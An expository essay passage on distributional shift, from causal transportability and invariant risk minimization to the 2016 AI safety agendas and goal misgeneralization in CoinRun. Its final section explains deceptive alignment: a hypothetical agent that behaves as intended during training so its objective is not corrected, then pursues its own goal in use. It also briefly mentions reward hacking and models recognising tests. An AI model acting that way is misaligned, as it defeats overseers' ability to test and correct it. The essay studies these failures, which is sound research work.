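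Bareinboim and Pearl, in *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, proved a similar result for several source populations. Combining sources can sometimes provide enough information to transfer a causal result to the target population, even when no single source does.

### Where the diagram comes from

These proofs take the diagram as given. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that drawing it takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram, because the analyst must also know which mechanisms differ between the populations. An analyst without that knowledge would have to point a square at every variable, and then nothing from the trial would carry over. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) suggests that algorithms might help infer missing diagrams from data, but the proxy example shows that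 data can't always determine which diagram is correct.

The statistician Andrew Gelman has disputed how much the diagrams add. In *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), he accused the two of putting down statisticians out of apparent ignorance of the field, and quoted their claim to have a new methodology for establishing external validity. He had earlier written, in *long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), that he found such problems easier to think about with multilevel models. When Bareinboim asked what such models guarantee, Gelman replied in *progress bayesian methods have moved from plaything to practical tool* (2012) that their results also hold whenever their assumptions do.

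A multilevel model lets each city's effect vary around a common average and estimates how much the cities vary. Suppose trials in many cities had shown that the effect on old people varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. This alone would give New York's estimate of 16 a standard deviation of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points. A selection diagram is cruder, because it can only represent a mechanism as the same or as one that may differ in any way. But a single trial provides no data on how much cities vary, so the multilevel modeller has to rely on outside knowledge too. I think the two methods are complementary, since a multilevel model doesn't by itself show which variables to adjust for.

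Huitfeldt (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine*, argues that we should pay more attention to the scale on which we measure an effect. Suppose a drug cuts old people's risk of a stroke from 10% to 5% in Los Angeles, and untreated old people in New York have a risk of 40%. The treated risk in New York would be 35% if the drug removes 5 percentage points, but 20% if it halves the risk. A selection diagram would have a square pointing to stroke, and the algorithm would find no formula.

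*Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, a reply to Huitfeldt, points out that his cases depend on assumptions about the form of the outcome equation, which a standard diagram does not specify. An analyst can add such an assumption to a diagram, but still needs a medical reason to think that the drug halves the risk.

### Causes, effects and unlabelled data

Anyone who trains a predictor must similarly judge what will stay the same. As the first section explained, if x causes y, p(y|x) tends to remain stable when p(x) changes, while if y causes x, p(x|y) is the stable part. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), this idea began with covariate shift, when researchers noticed that many classifiers predict causes from effects.

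The theory also predicts when extra unlabelled inputs can improve a predictor, which is a separate question from shift. If x causes y, and the mechanism is independent of p(x), then learning more about p(x) gives no information about p(y|x), so extra unlabelled inputs shouldn't help. If y causes x, they can help, for example when the inputs form clusters that match the classes.

Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published experiments on semi-supervised learning, which trains on both labelled and unlabelled data. They judged that y caused some of the inputs in seven regression datasets, and unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven (p = 0.016). On the nine datasets where they judged that the inputs caused y, unlabelled data usually brought little improvement (p = 0.65). They sorted these datasets before the analysis, but the sorting was subjective. A non-significant result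 on nine datasets is also only weak evidence that unlabelled data don't help. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar findings in language processing.

Many predictors use both causes and effects of y. A doctor might predict lung disease from smoking, a cause, and coughing, an effect. If a new cough medicine becomes popular, p(y|x) changes even though the disease hasn't. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) observes that covariate shift is itself an untestable assumption with causal content, so researchers who assume it are making a causal assumption even if they don't draw a causal diagram.

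### Using stability to find causes

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reversed this reasoning by using stability to find causes instead of predicting stability from known causes. Their method needs data from several environments, such as hospitals or experimental conditions. The distribution of y given all its direct causes is the same in every environment, as long as no environment acts on y itself.

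For example, suppose y = c + ε and e = y + η, so c causes y and y causes e. The noise terms ε and η each have variance 1. The variance of c is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. The table shows the best linear predictor of y from each set of inputs, with its average squared error in brackets.

| Inputs | First environment | Second environment | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2.00) | 0 (5.00) | No |
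| e | 0.67e (0.67) | 0.83e (0.83) | No |
| c | c (1.00) | c (1.00) | Yes |
| c and e | 0.5c + 0.5e (0.50) | 0.5c + 0.5e (0.50) | Yes |

The method tests every set of inputs and reports only the inputs that appear in every set that passes. Here it reports c. If the true set of causes has a 95% chance of passing its test, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported input is a cause. If the two environments were identical, even the empty set would pass, and the method would report nothing.

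Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. One gene's activity varied more in cells that had other genes disabled than in undisturbed cells. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a candidate cause.

The method requires that the environment not act on y, and the clinic's referral centre breaks this requirement. Doctors refer patients there for being ill, so the risk at each age is different there, and the method would reject age as a sufficient set of causes even if it were the only cause.

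### Invariant risk minimization

The method above requires each input to be a possible cause, but individual pixels usually aren't. In 2019, Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which trains a neural network to produce features for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method, IRM, on coloured digits. The label depended on the digit's shape, but 25% of the labels were flipped at random, so no classifier using shape alone could exceed 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. An ordinary network relied on colour and classified 17% of the test digits correctly, while IRM classified 67% correctly.

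Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in 2020 that IRM can fail if there are fewer training environments than misleading features, even when the relations are linear. They also showed that in nonlinear problems IRM can fail badly on data unlike the training data. The table above contains a simple case. IRM is designed to find the most accurate predictor that is stable in training, so it would choose 0.5c + 0.5e. If the variance of η rises to 16 in deployment, that predictor's average squared error rises from 0.5 to 4.25, while the error from using c alone stays at 1. A third training environment with a different variance of η would have revealed the problem.

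IRM's success with the coloured digits shows that the idea can work when the environments differ in the right way. But developers usually can't arrange that, and IRM was among the methods with no clear advantage in DomainBed.

### Trials and target populations in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to relax the requirements of selection diagrams. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for finding suitable adjustment variables when the diagram is unknown. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) points out that the standard theory requires both populations to share the same variables, diagram and meaning for each intervention, and treats this as a special case of a more general problem. *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure* (2026) addresses the choice behind the stroke example between assuming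 that average outcomes carry over and assuming that only a measure of the effect does.

The methods are also spreading to new fields. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) proposes using them in software engineering, where experiments often rely on small samples of students.

In medicine, *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) cites evidence that bias from poor external validity can be substantial and may exceed bias from flaws within a study. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial on using trials to decide whom to treat, warns that a change in the standard of care is harder to handle than a different mix of patients. After such a change, a model may rank patients wrongly even if they resemble those in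 the trial. The tutorial recommends retraining or a formal transportability analysis. If retraining isn't feasible, it advises using the model only for the kinds of patients on whom the trial provides strong evidence.

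## Distributional shift in the 2016 AI safety agendas

In 2015 and 2016, researchers concerned about accidents with autonomous systems began to include differences between training and deployment data among the problems of AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm. A doctor can decline to use a model on patients unlike those in the trial, but an autonomous system may have nobody to make that decision for it.

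### Two documents from 2015

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, a research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), alongside an open letter that about 8,600 people signed. Russell and colleagues point out that a proof of safety has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", so it guarantees nothing where φ is false. Suppose engineers prove that a delivery robot never hits anyone, assuming that nobody near it moves faster than 2 metres per second. Their proof doesn't cover a child who runs faster than that. Russell and colleagues also note that learning theory's guarantees mostly cover i.i.d. data, an assumption they consider somewhat unrealistic, and that even these guarantees need prohibitively large samples.

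Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student in machine learning, was more specific about shift in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015). He asks whether AI deserves as much engineering care as a bridge, and whether it needs further precautions. He discusses changed data under the first question. His example is a classifier for names in text, which Daumé and Marcu found to be 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked similar. He adds that researchers know very few practically relevant conditions under which a model trained in one situation will work in another.

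Steinhardt then lists five research directions for reducing long-term risk, including transparency and the learning of human values, but not robustness to changes in data. A year later, he helped write a paper that listed such robustness as one of the five main problems of AI safety.

### The cleaning robot and the speech recogniser

Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). In a post announcing it, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical, and wanted to ground the discussion in real machine learning research.

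Amodei and colleagues sort accidents into three groups by cause. In the first, the designers choose the wrong objective. In the second, they find it impractical to check the right one often enough. Distributional shift belongs to the third, in which the objective is right but the system makes bad decisions because its data were poor or its model was too simple.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot was trained on factory floors, it might use harsh cleaning materials that ruin an office. It might also wash a pet with soap, having never encountered one before. Some of the researchers had trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and found that the programs did very poorly on noisy speech but were often highly confident in their mistakes.

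This misplaced confidence is their main concern. If a program gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, the case might never reach a doctor for checking. A program that controls a power grid might be confident but wrong that a region is short of power, and overload the grid. Safety checks can fail in the same way if they rely on trained models, for example to judge whether the route ahead is clear.

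"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, formalizes the problem as a model that trains on a distribution p₀ and then faces a distribution p\*, with many labels from p₀ and few or none from p\*. The paper defines success by two aims. The model should often perform well on p\*, and it should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Importance weighting already served the first aim, and Chow's rule and Bishop's novelty detector served the second.

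"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions concept drift in a single clause, as another way to formalise distributional shift, and sets it aside for simplicity. It therefore also leaves out the question of when to forget old data.

### Their objections to the standard assumptions

Amodei and colleagues begin with importance weighting, which they say has very large or even infinite variance unless p₀ and p\* are close. The alternative is to use a model family that contains the true rule, so that the same model is best under both distributions. Large neural networks might make this assumption more realistic. But even a family containing every possible computer program would not be enough, because a finite dataset only lets a learner choose among programs up to a certain length, and the true rule might be longer.

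Both methods assume covariate shift, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls "very strong" and "untestable". According to the paper, a system that relies on an untestable assumption could fail without anyone noticing. The clinic example supports this objection, since the patients' ages alone could refute the assumption that p(x|y) is fixed but not the assumption that p(y|x) is fixed. A few diagnoses could test either assumption, so the objection is strongest when a system has to act before anyone can check its answers.

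"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges that assumptions such as a fixed p(x|y) are usually easier to test, but objects that methods based on them model how the inputs are generated, and do even worse than ordinary classifiers when the model is wrong. This is true of many such methods, but the procedure that Saerens and colleagues had published 14 years earlier needs only well-calibrated probabilities from a classifier, with no model of the inputs.

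Amodei and colleagues are more hopeful about partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of the data and leave the rest open. Their example is a linear regression

y = w·x + v

where the noise v averages zero at every x. The noise can otherwise have any shape, and it can be larger for some inputs than for others. The assumption implies that

E[x(y − w·x)] = 0

This gives one equation for each input variable, which is normally enough to solve for w. The same w minimises the squared error whatever the distribution of inputs. The general approach, which economists call the method of moments, is to choose the parameters that make certain averages zero, as the theory implies they should be.

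The regression still assumes that the average of y follows a straight line. It would fail on Shimodaira's curve, where the best line depends on the inputs. Amodei and colleagues wonder whether such models can handle complex situations or will only give cautious predictions.

### Estimating error without labels

Another option is to model only a predictor's mistakes. Unsupervised risk estimation, which Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian introduced in 2010, estimates the error rate in deployment from unlabelled cases. Amodei and colleagues suggest this might work even after a drastic change in the data, because the analyst only needs to detect that the error rate is high.

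The usual assumption is that several sources of evidence err independently. Suppose three classifiers answer the same yes-or-no question, their mistakes are independent, and each is equally accurate in both classes. Let pᵢ be the accuracy of classifier i, and let cᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin toss. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of cases on which they agree, aᵢⱼ, satisfies

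2aᵢⱼ − 1 = cᵢcⱼ

The three pairs give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first classifier is

c₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of deployment cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and the first classifier is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which uses no labels, gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the analyst must also know that at least one classifier does better than chance.

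Now suppose conditions change so that 30% of cases are of a new kind on which all three classifiers give the same wrong answer. The classifiers do as well as before on the rest.

| Classifier | True accuracy before | True accuracy after | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 63% | 92% |
| Second | 80% | 56% | 88% |
| Third | 70% | 49% | 81% |

The estimated accuracies rise as the true accuracy falls, because the method counts shared mistakes as agreement on the right answer. Classifiers trained on the same data could easily share mistakes, since they all lacked the same examples. With only three classifiers, the method can therefore fail without warning, as covariate shift methods can. A fourth classifier would allow a partial check, because four accuracies would then have to account for six agreement rates.

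The hope that estimating the error rate is easier than predicting well was also wrong in general, as Garg and colleagues proved in 2022.

### Acting on a warning

Amodei and colleagues also consider training a model on several distributions, in the hope that if it works on all of them, it will work on a new one. One of the researchers had found that this kind of training helped in speech recognition. The group stresses that developers should test such a model on distributions very different from any in its training data.

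Even a system that detects unfamiliar conditions perfectly must still decide what to do next. It could ask a person, but if its output is a long transcript or a plan, the right question may not be obvious, and in an emergency there may be no time. It could also switch to a cautious policy. Reachability analysis keeps a system in a region from which a known safe policy can always bring it back. Robust Markov decision processes handle uncertainty about the outcomes of actions by choosing the actions with the best worst case over a set of possibilities. As far as Amodei and colleagues knew, nobody had yet combined such policies with methods for detecting unfamiliar conditions.

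Chow's classifier could only answer or refuse, but an agent has more choices. It can move closer to a speaker it cannot hear, try a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting, or practise on accented speech. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this a mostly unexplored challenge and doesn't propose a method.

As an experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggest training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and requiring its confidence to stay accurate on noisy and accented speech. They would also like a single method that can estimate, or at least bound, a model's performance on new distributions across many tasks. The tasks they mention include Blitzer's product reviews and the image collections that Torralba and Efros compared. Garg and colleagues' confidence threshold was a later step towards such a method, but it doesn't provide bounds.

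### What the references include

The paper's 170 references cover all five safety problems, so they give only a rough idea of which earlier research on mismatch between training and deployment data it drew on.

| Line of research | Cited | Not cited |
|---|---|---|
| Sample selection bias | – | Heckman |
| Concept drift | Gama and colleagues; Herbster and Warmuth | Schlimmer and Granger; Widmer and Kubat |
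| Novelty detection | Methods for detecting changes over time | Bishop; one-class classifiers |
| Covariate shift | Shimodaira; the 2009 book | Kernel mean matching; KLIEP |
| Label shift | – | Saerens and colleagues |
| Domain adaptation | Blitzer and colleagues; domain-adversarial networks | Ben-David and colleagues |
| Worst-case training | Robust Markov decision processes | Distributionally robust optimization |
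| Causal transfer | A survey by Pearl | Pearl and Bareinboim on transportability |

The researchers may have known about the work they don't cite. They say they are describing a few illustrative approaches rather than reviewing the field, and the 2009 book they cite discusses both Heckman's correction and prior probability shift.

The paper cites domain-adversarial networks only when discussing reward hacking, where an agent finds an unintended way to score highly. It suggests using the same kind of training to prevent an agent from learning how its reward is generated. The paper also cites several econometricians on partially specified models, but not Heckman. One of its three references for the method of moments is "Networks and economic life", a chapter from a handbook of economic sociology, presumably by mistake.

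The most surprising omission by Amodei and colleagues is distributionally robust optimization. They compare a machine learning system to software with a contract, which states what the software will do under given conditions. The contract for most learned models is that they work if the training and test distributions are identical, which is rare and hard to check. Amodei and colleagues want weaker conditions that are easier to reason about. Distributionally robust optimization can provide such a contract by bounding the loss over every distribution in a stated set, and Steinhardt had mentioned robust optimization for this purpose a year earlier.

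### MIRI's agenda and the tank story

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, published its own agenda in July 2016. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, lists eight research topics. The first is inductive ambiguity identification, or getting a system to recognise when its training data leave the right answer open, and to ask a person only then.

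Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story about a neural network that the US Army supposedly trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, but all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so it had only learned to recognise brightness. They want a classifier that would detect the lack of Soviet tanks on cloudy days in its training data and request information about them.

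The story may not be true. Taylor and colleagues call it a "parable" and take it from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, not from a report by anyone who trained the network. They add a similar story that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told them about his own laboratory. A classifier learned to identify insects on microscope slides with high accuracy, but it was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day the slides were made. This account is closer to first-hand, though it comes from a conversation.

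### Why 95% was not enough

Taylor and colleagues look for guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They admit that this may seem extreme, but argue that a small mistake in a safety-critical system can be catastrophic. A low average loss allows such mistakes. A controller that makes a million decisions a day and is wrong once in 100,000 makes ten mistakes a day.

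This is one reason they reject conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. In a simple version, the analyst takes 99 labelled cases that the classifier did not train on and scores each by 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label. If the new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so there is a 95% chance that it is no higher than the 95th-lowest of the 99 earlier scores. If that 95th-lowest score is 0.7, the analyst keeps every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the classifier assigns a picture a 60% probability of showing an American tank and a 40% probability of showing a Soviet one, the picture gets both labels, which reveals the ambiguity.

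Taylor and colleagues object that the set still misses the true label up to 5% of the time, when even one error could be too many. They also object that the method assumes the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, which is only slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption. For example, if every earlier picture of a Soviet tank in the tank story was bright, the classifier could be almost certain that a bright picture of an American tank shows a Soviet one, and the set would then contain only the wrong label.

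### KWIK learning

"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh proposed in 2008, comes closer to the guarantee that Taylor and colleagues want. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. It answers only if they all agree, and otherwise asks a person for the label.

Suppose the learner starts with four hypotheses about which pictures to call "Soviet", and has seen only bright Soviet tanks and dark American ones.

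| Call it "Soviet" if | Soviet tank, bright | American tank, dark | American tank, bright | Soviet tank, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tank has a Soviet design | Soviet | American | American | Soviet |
| The picture is bright | Soviet | American | Soviet | American |
| Both are true | Soviet | American | American | American |
| Either is true | Soviet | American | Soviet | Soviet |

All four hypotheses fit the training data, but they don't all give the same label to a bright picture of an American tank, so the learner requests the correct one. The answer, "American", rules out the second and fourth hypotheses. The other two label a dark picture of a Soviet tank differently, so the learner requests that label too, which leaves only the correct hypothesis.

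Without noise in the labels, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis. A learner that starts with N hypotheses asks at most N − 1 questions, and it never gives a wrong answer if one of the hypotheses is correct. This holds for any sequence of pictures, even one an opponent chooses, so the training and deployment distributions can be completely different.

The guarantee holds only if the set includes the correct hypothesis. If the learner had started with only the second and fourth hypotheses, both would have classified the bright American tank as Soviet, and the learner would have given the wrong answer without asking. Adding hypotheses reduces this risk but makes the learner ask more questions. With 30 yes-or-no features and every possible rule as a hypothesis, the learner would have to ask about each of the billion or so combinations of features the first time it occurred.

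Taylor and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple cases, such as small sets of hypotheses or linear rules with few inputs. Szita and Szepesvári had developed a version that tolerates some kinds of missing hypothesis, but the number of questions could grow exponentially with the number of inputs even for linear rules, and nobody had a version for neural networks.

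### Old problem or new aim?

One could read the two agendas as renaming dataset shift. The formal problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with plenty of labels from one distribution and few or none from another, is the standard problem of the 2009 book. Amodei and colleagues say that shift already has a sizeable literature, and they spend most of their discussion on that literature. Taylor and colleagues say their version differs only slightly and the underlying technical challenge is the same.

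The case for a real change of aim rests mainly on systems that act. A robot's actions help determine what it sees next, whereas a classifier's labels usually don't affect which photographs it receives. People may also respond to a system, as spammers do to a filter. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks once they learn about the classifier. A single fixed p\* cannot represent either kind of feedback, so the definition in *Concrete Problems* omits part of what its own examples describe.

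A system that searches for the best option can end up selecting a classifier's mistakes. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then has to make a new screwdriver. It might make an extremely tiny one, because that is cheaper and the classifier still accepts it. Suppose the classifier is wrong about only one design in 10,000, always by accepting a useless one that is very cheap. If the system considers a million designs and makes the cheapest one that the classifier accepts, it will have about 100 useless designs to choose from and will pick one of them every time, so an error rate of 0.01% in testing becomes 100% in use.

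Taylor and colleagues want "conservative" concepts that exclude strange edge cases but still allow new examples. One-class classifiers and open-set recognition have a similar aim, but here unfamiliar inputs don't arrive by accident, because the system has an incentive to produce them.

On balance, the definition and most of the methods in *Concrete Problems* support the first reading, while its examples and its discussion of how agents should respond support the second. MIRI's agenda departs further from the older research because it replaces the goal of low average loss with a requirement to make no serious mistakes. But the only methods it presented with such a guarantee worked on very simple problems.

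*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) puts the two aims of 2016 under separate headings, "robustness" (withstanding hazards) and "monitoring" (identifying them). Steinhardt and Schulman co-wrote both this paper and the 2016 one.

The 2016 agendas also classify one kind of failure differently from each other. Suppose the cleaning robot recognises the pet, but learned from offices without animals that it should wash anything on the floor. It has no false beliefs about its surroundings, so better perception wouldn't help. The training data never showed whether its goal should include pets. Taylor and colleagues count this as inductive ambiguity, whereas Amodei and colleagues treat uncertainty about the objective as a separate problem of oversight. Neither agenda reports an experiment in which a trained agent fails this way.

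## The CoinRun experiment and goals that fail to carry over

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the kind of experiment that the 2016 agendas lacked. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They then changed the agents' surroundings. The agents remained as skilful but used their skills to go to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and describe their experiments as the first to demonstrate it.

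### A coin that moved

Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Hitting an obstacle kills the agent.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin at random places in new levels, and the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Moving right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

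Agents missed the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and higher percentages helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

In the older research's terms, this is covariate shift, since a coin earns the reward wherever it is and only the mix of levels changes. Importance weighting could not have helped the original agents, because the coin was at the end of every level they trained on. If 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, importance weighting would give a level with the coin in the middle a weight of 50.

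Success rates in this game are easy to misread, because an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found in *CoinRun* that their trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's rewards barely changed.

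### Same error rate, different failures

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already described this kind of failure. In its example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so it earns the same reward whether its objective is to reach doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might navigate skilfully to the red objects, in which case its capabilities would have carried over but not its objective.

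An error rate alone can't distinguish this from incompetence. Suppose two agents each play 100 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Outcome | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | 55 | 55 |
| Dies or gets stuck | 40 | 5 |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 5 | 40 |

Both agents fail in 45 levels. The first needs more practice with obstacles, which would do little for the second. The second needs training levels in which the coin is not at the end.

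A competent failure can also do more damage than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with one that chose a very bad order, the agent kept following it, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving, and did far worse than random movement. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which hurt its score much less.

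Identifying an agent's goal is harder than the table suggests. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if its behaviour achieves that goal well. They call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the system could also do the intended task after a little tuning. Neither condition requires the system to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues instead compare how probable an agent's path is for a program that heads towards some goal and for one that only reacts to the square in front of it. On a small grid, this method gave a path to the wrong goal a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and an incompetent path 7%. But the researchers had generated both kinds of path by rule, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

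Different parts of one CoinRun agent had learned different goals. Its critic, a network that estimates future reward, gave high estimates at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest just before the wall. Its actor, the network that chooses moves, simply went right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor passed through all 114 times it reached the wall.

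### The case for ordinary underdetermination

A sceptic can explain the CoinRun result without mentioning goals. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, just as the Soviet tanks in the tank story were always photographed on sunny days, so nothing in the data favoured the rule the researchers intended.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the same fault in prediction. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In applications from medical imaging to language processing, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting point. The models had similar test scores but behaved differently in "stress tests", which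 check behaviour that an ordinary test set doesn't cover.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the most accurate predictor in training has to use a misleading feature. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. The marks carry information about the diagnosis, so a classifier that ignored them would score worse in training. In an underspecified problem, a predictor that works in deployment would score just as well in training as one that doesn't. CoinRun is underspecified, since an agent that went for the coin would have earned just as much reward in training.

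Langosco and colleagues make this point themselves, and Shah and colleagues classify goal misgeneralization as part of the broader problem of robustness, which includes distributional shift and underspecification. The dispute is therefore about whether the narrower category is useful.

A goal can also fail to carry over when no information is missing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with a reward only for the light. The delay makes it clear that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that aims to press the button and one that aims to light the lamp would both press it as often as possible, so training, which selects agents only by their behavior, would not favor either.

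Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where apples earned points and shields only protected the agent from monsters. They trained agents on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer games, these agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, while agents trained on 100-step games did not.

### What each description predicts

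One way to detect underspecification is to train the same model several times and look for disagreement. This would have revealed little in CoinRun, because the agents behaved the same way with every random seed that Langosco and colleagues tried. The training method apparently favours running right, so a vote among several agents would favour it too. Moving the coin is also a stress test, and it exposes the fault under either description, but only if someone thinks to try it.

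Goal misgeneralization is a reason to record what an agent achieves when it fails, as well as how often it fails. Unlike underspecification, it also predicts that greater skill can make the consequences of failure worse, because a more capable agent is better at reaching the wrong goal.

Underspecification applies naturally to predictors, while describing them as having goals adds little. Shah and colleagues discuss a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures, and they interpret it as having the goal of detecting snow. We would make the same predictions about the classifier if we said only that it relies on snow.

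Skill and goal are also hard to separate in some agents. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set their own targets and plan how to reach them. It argues that better estimates of which targets are reachable reduce both kinds of failure, because judging a target requires skill and rejecting bad targets changes what the agent pursues.

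### Remedies and newer examples

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their algorithm explored 50 of these levels and produced two candidate goals, the coin and the end of the level. A person then chose one of the goals by picking between two pictures that represented them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that pursued both goals. Armstrong and colleagues present this as solving the CoinRun challenge, but the better agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

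*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a form of worst-case training in which an opponent picks levels with high regret, meaning the best reward achievable on a level minus the reward the agent gets. Regret is high where the coin is easy to reach but the agent runs past it, so the opponent finds the levels the agent needs to train on. If the opponent picked the levels with the lowest reward instead, it could choose ones where the coin is out of reach, which have zero regret and would teach the agent nothing. The paper reports that training on high-regret levels helps to mitigate goal misgeneralization. As with any uncertainty set, the opponent can only choose levels that the developers' generator can produce.

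Language models can fail much as the CoinRun agent did. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always "A". Every label was correct, but the model learned to choose answers by their position rather than their content.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow task, such as giving harmful advice, makes it behave badly on many others. The comparison is looser here because Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure that occurs despite correct feedback, whereas training on harmful advice teaches the wrong behaviour directly.

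### Models that recognise a test

Moving the coin reveals the CoinRun agent's goal because the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that would behave differently during training. Its developers want it to reach corner A of a grid, but its objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. There are two training rounds and three rounds of use, and if the agent goes to B during training, the training procedure will change its objective to A. It would therefore reach B three times by going to A in both training rounds and to B in use, but only once by going to B immediately. An agent that followed the first strategy would pass every test in training. Hubinger and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive alignment.

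In domain adaptation, researchers trained a separate classifier to tell two domains apart. Here, the model being tested may tell them apart itself and change its behavior accordingly, somewhat as spammers changed their emails in response to a filter.

The older theory still limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use. If no detector can flag tests more than 10 percentage points more often than ordinary use, then the frequency of any behaviour can differ by at most 10 points between the two. A behaviour with a larger difference would itself be a better detector.

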